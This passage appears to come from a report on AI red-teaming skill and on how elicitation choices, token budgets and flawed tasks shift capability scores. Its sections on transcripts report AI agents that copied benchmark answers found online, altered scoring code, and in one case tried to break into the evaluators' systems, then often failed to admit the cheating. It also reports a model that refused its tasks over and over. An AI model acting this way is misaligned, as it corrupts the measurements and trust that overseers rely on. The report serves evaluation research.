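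Expert hours are an imperfect measure of persistence, because a more knowledgeable or better-equipped team would finish sooner, but they do show how much persistence a given target requires of skilled testers. A tester who spent only an afternoon on the seven-hour model would probably have concluded that its safeguards held. The institute's testers had a reason to continue, since they had eventually succeeded every time before. Checkhov likewise kept adjusting his threads for days because he knew from Moscow that a higher reading was possible.

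Persistence is therefore partly a matter of knowing how long success usually takes, and publishing the hours makes that knowledge explicit. Collins wanted experimenters to report the difficulty of their work for this reason. But the figures need frequent revision, and they can't be used to decide how long to continue on a new model that may be stronger than any before it.

The other part of persistence is stamina, which is more physical. Testers who review violent or pornographic output told Ren and colleagues that the work exhausted them and that their employers offered little or no support. Microsoft's team argues that red-teamers need to be able to step away from disturbing material. But being able to endure a task is different from knowing how to do it, so stamina shouldn't count as tacit skill merely because it can't be put in a manual.

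Snap judgment is more plausibly somatic, since people probably acquire it by reading a great many replies. But a cyclist has no time to apply a formula for balancing, whereas a red-teamer can stop in the middle of a conversation, consult a manual and come back the next day. If someone discovered the right rules, a red-teamer could follow them slowly. Software, which has no body, also does part of the probing already. Somatic knowledge seems to account for rather little of the skill, beyond the practice that makes an expert fast.

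### Judging harm in context

After getting a reply, the red-teamer must decide whether it counts as a failure. The people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed found this hard. Two of them couldn't decide whether reproducing the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song infringed copyright. Another struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the one where he did his research. Some replies began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer. One participant pointed out that a model might answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional or wrong ones, which made it hard to decide whether the attack had succeeded.

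Red-teaming draws on several kinds of knowledge. A tester needs a chemist to find out whether instructions for a poison would work. Microsoft's team found that language models can grade simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so it brings in specialists. For the red-teamer, this knowledge is relational, because the chemist can tell her the answer and the obstacle is the cost of hiring him.

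Knowledge of what is appropriate is mostly collective. A South Korean participant pointed out that chatbots often begin a reply by calling the question a good one, which is ordinary in English but odd in Korean. Nobody could list every such convention, and the conventions change. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this knowledge cultural competence. They also name emotional intelligence, by which they mean the ability to ask how people might take a reply in different settings, or whether it makes the tester uncomfortable.

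A red-teamer's discomfort depends partly on the workplace, so it may differ from other people's. A woman who tested for AI-generated pornography told Ren and colleagues that a presentation of such material felt awkward when a male colleague gave it and much more normal when a woman did.

Collective knowledge also has to come from the right community. All 22 participants in the dataset study had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with specialists from other fields. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to customers of a shopping platform. Such testers may know very well what their colleagues would consider harmful, but that helps little if the model's users are elderly, or 12 years old, or live under different laws.

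People have tried to write this judgment down. Microsoft's team is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how a chatbot treats someone in distress. The guidelines describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and rank the possible harm by severity. Such examples can bring a newcomer's judgments closer to those of the people who chose the examples, but the newcomer still has to decide which example a new reply resembles.

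The Chinese interviewees described a much cruder method. The expert on the government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would produce any of them. At a social media company, four people divided a similar list among themselves and discussed little else. Any two testers using this method would agree on whether a listed word had appeared, but they would learn almost nothing about replies that did harm in ordinary words.

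### How much is merely secret

Secrecy hides some of what red-teamers know. Few people in industry would talk to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, and by early 2023 professional red-teamers already had their own invitation-only Slack group. Companies fear that disclosing what their testers found would damage their reputations. Testers also have a better reason for silence than the laser laboratories had, because a full account of a working attack could help someone misuse the model.

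It is harder to say how much would remain unwritten if everyone spoke freely. Members of the community that Inie and colleagues studied shared their attacks openly and credited one another, yet their knowledge was still scattered, badly recorded and poorly understood. Openness therefore removes only one obstacle to writing the skill down. However, the researchers recruited people who were already posting in public, and a study of secretive professionals might have found methods that these amateurs lacked.

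Employers also limit what testers can show. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red-teaming began only after the product had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win. Another said his team broke into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product, and angry managers then told them to stop. An outsider who read either team's final report might mistake the effect of these restrictions for a lack of skill.

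Some firms apparently don't regard the work as skilled. One firm's whole red team consisted of four part-time interns, and at another, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Beginners who work only with other beginners have little chance to learn by apprenticeship.

Closer contact can also have drawbacks. One participant warned that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, and so become predictable. Contact in red-teaming can therefore pass on the defenders' blind spots as well as useful habits like those that a visit to another laboratory passed on in Collins's laser study.

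### Whether the intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied confident judgments that turned out to be wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without weighing up alternatives. In a joint 2009 article, they agreed that expert intuition is worth trusting when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens next and the expert has had long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

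Red-teamers work in a fairly irregular environment. During the two months of interviews in 2022–23, participants saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. Models also respond partly at random, so a prompt may succeed once and then fail. For this reason, Microsoft's team ran each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias. Skill is possible despite randomness, as it is in poker, but a tester who tries each idea only once will draw many false conclusions. The broad strategies lasted longer than particular prompts, and FAR.AI's experts could not have beaten chance by so much if models failed without any pattern. An experienced red-teamer may well be good at judging which families of attack are promising but poor at judging whether last month's favourite attack still works.

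Feedback is the bigger problem. Testers learn within seconds that a probe has succeeded, at least when they can recognise a harmful answer, but they get no feedback when they miss a failure. Suppose a tester spends one hour on each subject with the model that took Davies's team 5 hours on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other subjects. She would find the easy failures but might well report that the biological safeguards were sound, and nothing in that hour would show her that she was wrong.

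FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are ambiguous in the same way. Its search found no universal jailbreak in either model, which may mean that none exists or that the techniques used could not find one. The second explanation is plausible because the UK AI Security Institute has a record of finding weaknesses in every system, but the institute may have counted lesser failures that FAR.AI's stricter definition excludes.

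After a model is released, internal testers can study some of the failures they missed. Inie and colleagues note that people posted failures within hours whenever a major company released a new model. But testers would see only the failures people chose to publish, and a criminal with a working attack has good reason to keep it secret.

Experience may even make a tester overconfident. If she expects role-play to work, she will try it most often, and since nearly every model fails somewhere, she will find plenty of confirmation. One professional told Inie and colleagues that he could not think of a time when his team had failed to make a model misbehave. His record shows that the models had weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that he found the worst ones or would know when to keep looking.

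Inie and colleagues see red-teaming as a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem with no clear stopping rule and no complete list of solutions. They conclude that red-teaming requires intuition. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the same features make intuition harder to acquire. Red-teamers may have to rely on intuition because they have nothing better, but that doesn't show that it is accurate.

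How far to trust a red-teamer's intuition depends on what she uses it for. A hunch about what to try next deserves some trust, because she can check it in minutes and loses little if it is wrong. Her feeling that the model has no serious failures left deserves very little, although it matters most to anyone deciding whether to release the model. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often expert in only some parts of their job, without knowing which parts.

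Better practice could supply some of the missing feedback. One participant in 2022–23 wrote a model's hidden instructions himself, including an answer it must never reveal, so he could tell for certain whether an attack had extracted it. If a colleague had planted the secret without telling him what it was, he could also have learned what he had missed. Such training would improve his judgment of real models only to the extent that planted faults resemble the ones developers leave in by accident.

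## How much a model's score depends on the elicitation

A change in how testers run a model can move its score by less than one percentage point or by more than 80, depending on the model, the tasks and the change. Elicitors therefore have good reason to think their choices matter. But most published comparisons vary the model's training, the software around it or its budget, which could have large effects even if competent elicitors differed little from one another.

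### What developers and evaluators add

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much an evaluator could improve a model's performance beyond what its developer had already achieved. It wanted to estimate roughly how large a safety margin evaluators should allow in case someone improved a model after its evaluation, or stole it and improved it. METR built a series of agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran them on 195 fairly easy tasks, including coding puzzles, server repairs, estimation problems and two simple hacking exercises. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, and performance had levelled off by that point.

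METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 with the same simple scaffold, which provided only a command line and Python. The raw model, trained only to predict text, solved 5 per cent of the tasks, give or take 2 points. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools (post-training), solved 30 per cent, give or take 6. METR puts the gain at 26 points before rounding, about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

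METR then kept the June version and improved everything else. It added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and adjusted the prompts. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes represented roughly a year of work on scaffolds and raised the score from 30 to 38 per cent. The gain was not statistically significant, so the true effect might have been zero.

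METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The experiment supports this only for the techniques METR tried. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it never trained the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. Dangerous tasks may also leave more room for improvement than the everyday ones OpenAI had trained for. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5 per cent may be partly due to poor elicitation. That would make OpenAI's contribution look larger than it was.

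In that experiment, METR also ran the same GPT-4 model with two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold. An evaluator who had used only one of these public scaffolds would have underestimated the model, with no obvious sign of the mistake.

Later in 2024, METR had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. A small amount of work on the scaffold improved performance substantially, but many of the remaining failures looked fixable when time ran out. The models had not outperformed the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It had developed its scaffolds around GPT-4, and a new kind of model may well have needed different handling. More time or a more experienced team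 might have solved the problem, but one evaluation isn't enough to tell which.

### The claim about training compute

People sometimes say that good elicitation is worth five to twenty times more training compute, the computing used to train a model. The figures come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They wanted a common unit for comparing techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, since a ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a quiz may represent very different improvements.

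Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a score p* with the help of some technique, and that a model without the technique would need an amount C′ to reach the same score. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Learning to use tools therefore improved Toolformer's scores on those benchmarks by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Toolformer also had a tool for translation, but showed no significant improvement there.

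Davidson and his colleagues took all their scores from other people's papers. Few of those papers had tested models of every size, so most of the estimates, including this one, are lower bounds. They express little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the techniques they surveyed came out above 5, and many above 20. One estimate, for fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, exceeded 3,900.

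These numbers are weak evidence of how much a skilled elicitor adds. They compare results with and without a technique, on benchmarks where its inventors had usually shown that it worked. Some of the gains also required far more computing each time the model ran. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best made the model about 200 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues did not count the human labour of developing the techniques, which is where skill would show up. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, so an elicitor today can benefit from them without knowing that they exist.

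### Two harnesses for one model

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for one model on the day of its launch. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in the other. (ARC Prize counts the scaffold as part of the harness.)

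In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used two features of OpenAI's service. One preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, condensed long conversations so that the model could keep using its earlier work.

Neither budget nor the amount of reasoning requested can explain the difference. The better score cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but at the same maximum setting the model scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. At the low setting the gap was over 80 points, from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", the model scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter.

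ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same plain interface, and it now publishes scores from both harnesses. Someone worried about misuse would care more about the Provider Adapter score, since a customer could use the same features. Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead readers. TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9 per cent had spread alongside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made this comparison without a warning.

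OpenAI had found the problem two months earlier, and its account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), shows what an elicitor's skill can consist of. Staff became suspicious because GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on puzzles that looked easier than things it could already do. They examined the model's attempts and saw that it dwelt on every move as though the game were new. They then noticed that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. After they changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

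OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion. The diagnosis took judgment and some experience, since OpenAI had already seen other testers' harnesses drop reasoning messages. Anyone can now apply the remedy by turning on two settings. The short thread in the sapphire experiments was similar, in that it mattered a great deal but could be explained in one sentence once somebody realised it needed explaining.

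### Larger token budgets

Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model may use on each task, to keep tests affordable and comparable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to set this cap at 2.5 million for hacking tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described runs with a cap of 50 million, carried out alongside similar tests by the company Irregular. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

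Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would see about 17 per cent, and could not tell from that score alone that the model was still improving.

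A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI reports in a later article, *More compute, more capability*, that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The cap therefore distorts the 80 per cent time horizon, a common summary of ability. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the newest models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

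Larger inference budgets have different effects in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets on five further benchmarks. They used the same scaffold for every run, so differences in software could not account for the results.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
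|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The size of a gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's article reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks, measured from 1 million tokens. The table measures from the larger budgets that testers already tend to use, so the two can both be right even though they seem to conflict. A reported gain from a bigger budget, or lack of one, is of little use without the starting budget.

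The models could also submit many answers on each task. In half of the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Whether an evaluation should supply such feedback depends on the threat. A burglar finds out at once whether a lock has opened, but someone following a model's medical advice may not find out for months whether it was right.

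More tokens don't always help, even in hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a test of an unnamed "Model E" on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A substantially larger token budget brought only a negligible improvement, even though the model had run into its limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed. A model that has made a fatal mistake early on will use up whatever budget it has. However, the experiments compared limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, and AISI saw some of its late successes only beyond 10 million.

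To isolate the effect of budget, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking a finished run and calculating what it would have scored if it had stopped sooner, which keeps the model, the tasks and even the individual moves the same. Comparing token use across different models is much less informative. For example, on BOTS, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek runs used. One drawback of cutting a run short afterwards is that the model might have planned differently if it had known about the smaller budget.

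### Separating skill from budget, tools and access

An elicitor's results depend on her computing budget, her tools, her access to the model and her skill. Tools include the scaffold and its settings. Access covers how much time she has, whether she may fine-tune the model, and whether she can see or preserve its reasoning. Measuring the effect of any one of the four requires holding the other three constant.

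| Cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | One model and scaffold with different token limits | AISI's hacking tasks; McFadyen and colleagues |
| Tools | One model with different software, at similar cost | ARC Prize's two harnesses; METR's scaffolds |
| Access | One team with more and less time or permission | Only hints, such as METR's ten days with o1-preview |
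| Skill | Different people with the same model, tasks, budget, tools and access | None of these studies |

Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with elicitation, such as faulty tasks or the way cheating is scored. METR's estimate of one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, as eWeek reported in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

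Some studies have come close to testing skill. The American and British government institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) assessed the same early version of OpenAI's o1, but each used its own methods, so a difference in their findings could have come from the methods rather than from skill. In red-teaming, FAR.AI compared experts with random search, but not with beginners or with one another.

None of these studies can show how many points a skilled elicitor adds, because none gave different people the same model, tasks and budget. The large effects of budget and settings leave open how much skill matters. A bad choice can lower a score a lot, so the skill of the person choosing may matter, but a newcomer can copy many good choices. Even a small budget may reflect poor judgment more than a lack of money. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 100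 such tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000.

An experiment to measure directly how much the elicitor's skill matters would not be hard to design. Twelve elicitors, some experienced and some new, could each get the same model, the same practice tasks, $5,000 of computing and a week. A separate team could then run the finished setups on tasks that none of the elicitors had seen. Skill would hardly matter for that model if the scores ranged from 41 to 45 per cent and repeated runs of a single setup varied as much, but it would matter a great deal if the scores ranged from 25 to 60 per cent. Giving half of the newcomers a written protocol would also show how much of the experienced elicitors' advantage the protocol could supply.

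Such an experiment could show who did better but not how much everyone had missed. To measure that, the organisers need to know what the model can do, and one way is to hide a known ability on purpose. METR suggests that evaluators check their procedure on a "password-locked" model. Researchers measure a model's ability, then train it to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret password. They then give the model to an elicitor who doesn't have the password.

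Suppose the model solves 60 per cent of some tasks with the password and 20 per cent without it. An elicitor who gets it to 50 per cent without the password has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or three quarters. The organisers could compare people this way, or techniques such as rewording the prompt, showing the model worked examples and fine-tuning it. They would have to enter the password to check that the training had left the ability intact.

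The method has weaknesses as an examination. A trained lock, like the planted secrets in red-team practice, may not resemble the accidental obstacles in an ordinary model. Candidates would also know there was something to find, whereas an elicitor working with a new model doesn't know this and must decide when to give up. The organisers could reduce this advantage by including some models without a lock.

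Readers of published evaluations often can't separate the causes, because the authors leave out the settings. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 academic papers that tested language models. Of the full texts they examined, only 18.4 per cent gave the date of the test. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent stated whether the testers had turned reasoning on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

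The audit also used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150, to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so the auditors usually had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The researchers behind those papers may have been more careful in other ways too, so neither figure is clearly right for the whole literature.

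This lag concerns the choice of model and doesn't measure how well anyone elicited it. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine shortcomings, including weaker tools and scaffolds, together leave about 12 per cent of the best system's ability. They acknowledge that four of the nine factors also involve a change of model, and that multiplying them assumes independence. They also cite METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but METR's figures don't support that. In those figures, OpenAI's post-training mattered about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's own elicitation mattered less.

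### Whether newer models need less elicitation

Some of this evidence suggests that elicitors are becoming less important. In 2024, a developer's training improved GPT-4 more than a year of METR's work on scaffolds did. Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step, once a famous trick, helped more recent models less. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting, so an elicitor who chose the wrong one would have lost about three points. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models start to succeed with fewer tokens.

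Token limits, by contrast, affect the scores of newer models more. Until late 2025, a tight limit did little harm in hacking tests, because models got stuck early and wasted the extra tokens. Newer models can use them. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the upward trend in time horizons over the past year became about 60 per cent steeper. Evaluators who kept to the old limit would therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last, even if their skill had not declined. New models also do worse than their predecessors on between 10 and 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

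These findings are compatible if elicitation has several parts. Newer models probably depend less on clever wording, because their developers have trained them to follow instructions and plan. They still need enough budget and a scaffold that suits them, and failing to provide these now hides more ability than it used to. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has applied a fixed amount of skilled effort to successive models and compared the gains.

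Elicitors also depend more on the developer than they used to. The hidden reasoning in Astra's better run passed through OpenAI's own service in a form that outsiders can't read. An independent elicitor can turn this feature on, but she can't build a substitute or inspect what it preserves. If a developer forgot to mention such a setting, or preferred a low score, the elicitor might recognize from general experience that something was wrong but not know what to change.

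### A 12-point gain across a threshold

In an invented example, a developer has promised extra security for any model that solves at least 40 of 100 network-attack tasks. An evaluator runs the model with 2 million tokens per task and a scaffold that discards the oldest messages. The model solves 33, and she could honestly report that it falls below the threshold. Instead she tries changes to the setup on separate practice tasks, then measures each setup on the original 100.

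| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 2 million tokens, oldest messages discarded | 33 |
| 20 million tokens, oldest messages discarded | 34 |
| 2 million tokens, oldest messages summarised | 35 |
| 20 million tokens, oldest messages summarised | 41 |
| The same, with a version of the model that doesn't refuse | 43 |
| The same, with an instruction not to wait for approval | 45 |

The model is now over the threshold, and she wants to know what put it there. If she counts the larger budget first, it adds 1 point and the summaries add 7. If she counts the summaries first, they add 2 and the budget adds 6. Neither order is more correct, because the two changes depend on each other. The larger budget allows a longer run, which helps little if the model forgets how the run began, and the summaries prevent that forgetting but help little when the run is short. Access to the version that doesn't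 refuse, which only the developer could provide, added 2 points.

Her skill seems to account for the last 2 points, which she gained by reading transcripts and noticing that the model kept stopping to ask permission. But she also had to suspect that the scaffold was discarding something important, and try both changes together after each had done almost nothing alone. A less experienced evaluator might have tested only the larger budget, seen a gain of 1 point and concluded that the model had reached its limit. If the next version of the scaffold summarises old messages automatically, the same points will come from the tools, whoever runs the test.

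Chance also affects the score. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of such attacks, the standard error of the final score is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 points, so the model's success rate on all such attacks could plausibly lie anywhere between 35 and 55 per cent. The improvement is more certain, because both scores come from the same tasks. If the model solved 14 tasks it had previously failed and failed 2 it had previously solved, a split at least that uneven would arise by luck only about 4 times in 1,000.

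A safety margin might have spared her the work. Adding METR's 2024 gain of 8 points to the first score gives 41, just enough to trigger the extra security. That is a coincidence, since METR's figure came from easier tasks and a much older model, and AISI's example of a larger budget implies a gain of 25 points. If the developer chose the threshold of 40 by looking at earlier models run with 2 million tokens and a scaffold with poor memory, it also needs to rerun those models with the better setup before it can interpret a score of 45.

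## Telling real results from artifacts in evaluation transcripts

A score of 45 out of 100 reflects a model's ability only if the 45 successes came from that ability and the 55 failures from the lack of it. Evaluators have found many successes and failures that had other causes. A grader usually reports only a pass or a fail, so evaluators have to read the transcripts to find out which results to believe.

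### Passes that came from a shortcut

A model can pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, which are models working in a loop with tools, that had to answer factual questions by searching the web. Some found the test's data set on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark, and copied the answers. Other agents altered the code that scored them, or wrote programs that gave the right output only for the inputs the grader would try. Some cases are harder to classify. One agent had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's scripts, but took the result from accompanying text files. That is a failure if the test is meant to measure skill at running scientific software, but arguably a success if it is meant to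 measure skill at finding results.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its past evaluations for such shortcuts. Hamin and Edelman published the findings in November 2025.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs that passed by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
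| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Looked up later code that already contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without repairing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 hacking tasks) | Knocked out the target without using the specified weakness | 4.8% |

Rates vary widely around these averages. CAISI ran five models through SWE-bench Verified once each and found seven false successes, two by OpenAI's o3 and five by its o4-mini. Those five make up 1 per cent of o4-mini's runs, but only 0.2 per cent of all 2,490. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few faulty tasks. Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. On Cybench, all 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing had tried to guess an answer at least once, and no guess succeeded.

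*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes how CAISI used a panel of three language models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read. Each model received a transcript, the intended solution and a rubric of written criteria, with examples of what should and shouldn't count as cheating. The rubric also had an "other" category for kinds of cheating it didn't list. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases where the average was at least 5.

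Staff developed the rubric and checked by hand every successful case that CAISI reported. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that they began with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers, which might flag any use of the internet, then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the criteria. Where the three models disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule. This procedure removes false alarms well, but the percentages are lower bounds because nobody checks a transcript that none of the three models flags.

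CAISI's staff also had to define cheating, and their definition depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule. The old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade models to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, but CAISI considered it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, since human researchers often do. A reviewer who followed the written rule would have marked this legitimate work as cheating.

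The UK's AISI counts attempts to cheat as well as successes. In July 2026, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating in hacking tests had tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules, which doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI examined five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of cases. Comparing that figure with CAISI's 0.3 per cent for Cybench can't show that cheating has become more common, because AISI's figure counts attempts and CAISI's counts passes.

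AISI saw no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheated. But CAISI's *Background* cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings may be right, because a model facing an impossible task can pass only by cheating. One of AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert.

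In AISI's experiments, models that had cheated did not reliably admit it when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore still reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, though this doesn't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

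### Failures that came from the test

Mistakes that lower a score attract less suspicion than mistakes that raise it, because a low score looks like an ordinary result. In 2025 AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. Staff first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noticed that one model, B4, kept refusing. They then checked the length of all the transcripts. About 30 per cent of B4's were about 800 messages long, and nearly all of those messages were apologies that B4 had submitted as answers. B4 submitted 60,000 answers in 710 attempts, and the grader marked every apology wrong.

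Once the staff knew about B4's refusals, they could count them by searching for the apology. This worked because B4 repeated the same apology. Dubois and colleagues' keyword search had failed on models that varied their refusals. But counting the refusals did not show what B4 could have done without them. AISI concluded that it could make no claim about tasks B4 had not attempted, and that B4 might have scored much higher.

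Faulty software has similar effects. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10 per cent just by installing missing software packages. On HCAST, a set of METR's tasks, a scoring bug caused a 16 per cent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger distortion in tau-bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can do customer service for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to consult a database and obey a written policy on matters such as refunds. The benchmark has 50 tasks. A common score is the chance that an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row, averaged over the tasks:

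pass^5 = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

Here T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, cᵢ is the number of successful runs, and C(a, 5) is the number of ways to choose 5 items from a. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the task contributes 56/252, or about 0.22. The measure is strict, as it should be for an agent that will deal with thousands of customers, but a task whose recorded answer is wrong contributes almost nothing, however good the agent is.

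The researchers looked for tasks that hardly any agent passed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Two language models then judged whether the failed runs were real failures, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had an expected answer that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as under-elicitation by nearly 50 per cent, because the original score was about half of the corrected one. Better prompting could not have recovered the difference, since the fault was in the tasks.

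The doubling should be interpreted with care, because removing tasks that agents almost never pass will raise any average, whether the tasks are flawed or merely hard. The two averages imply that agents scored less than 2 per cent on the flawed tasks, so the correction depends on the hand check. The rubric also had the language models disregard any run that had passed, so they could not find tasks that were too lenient. Searching for those too might have produced a smaller rise.

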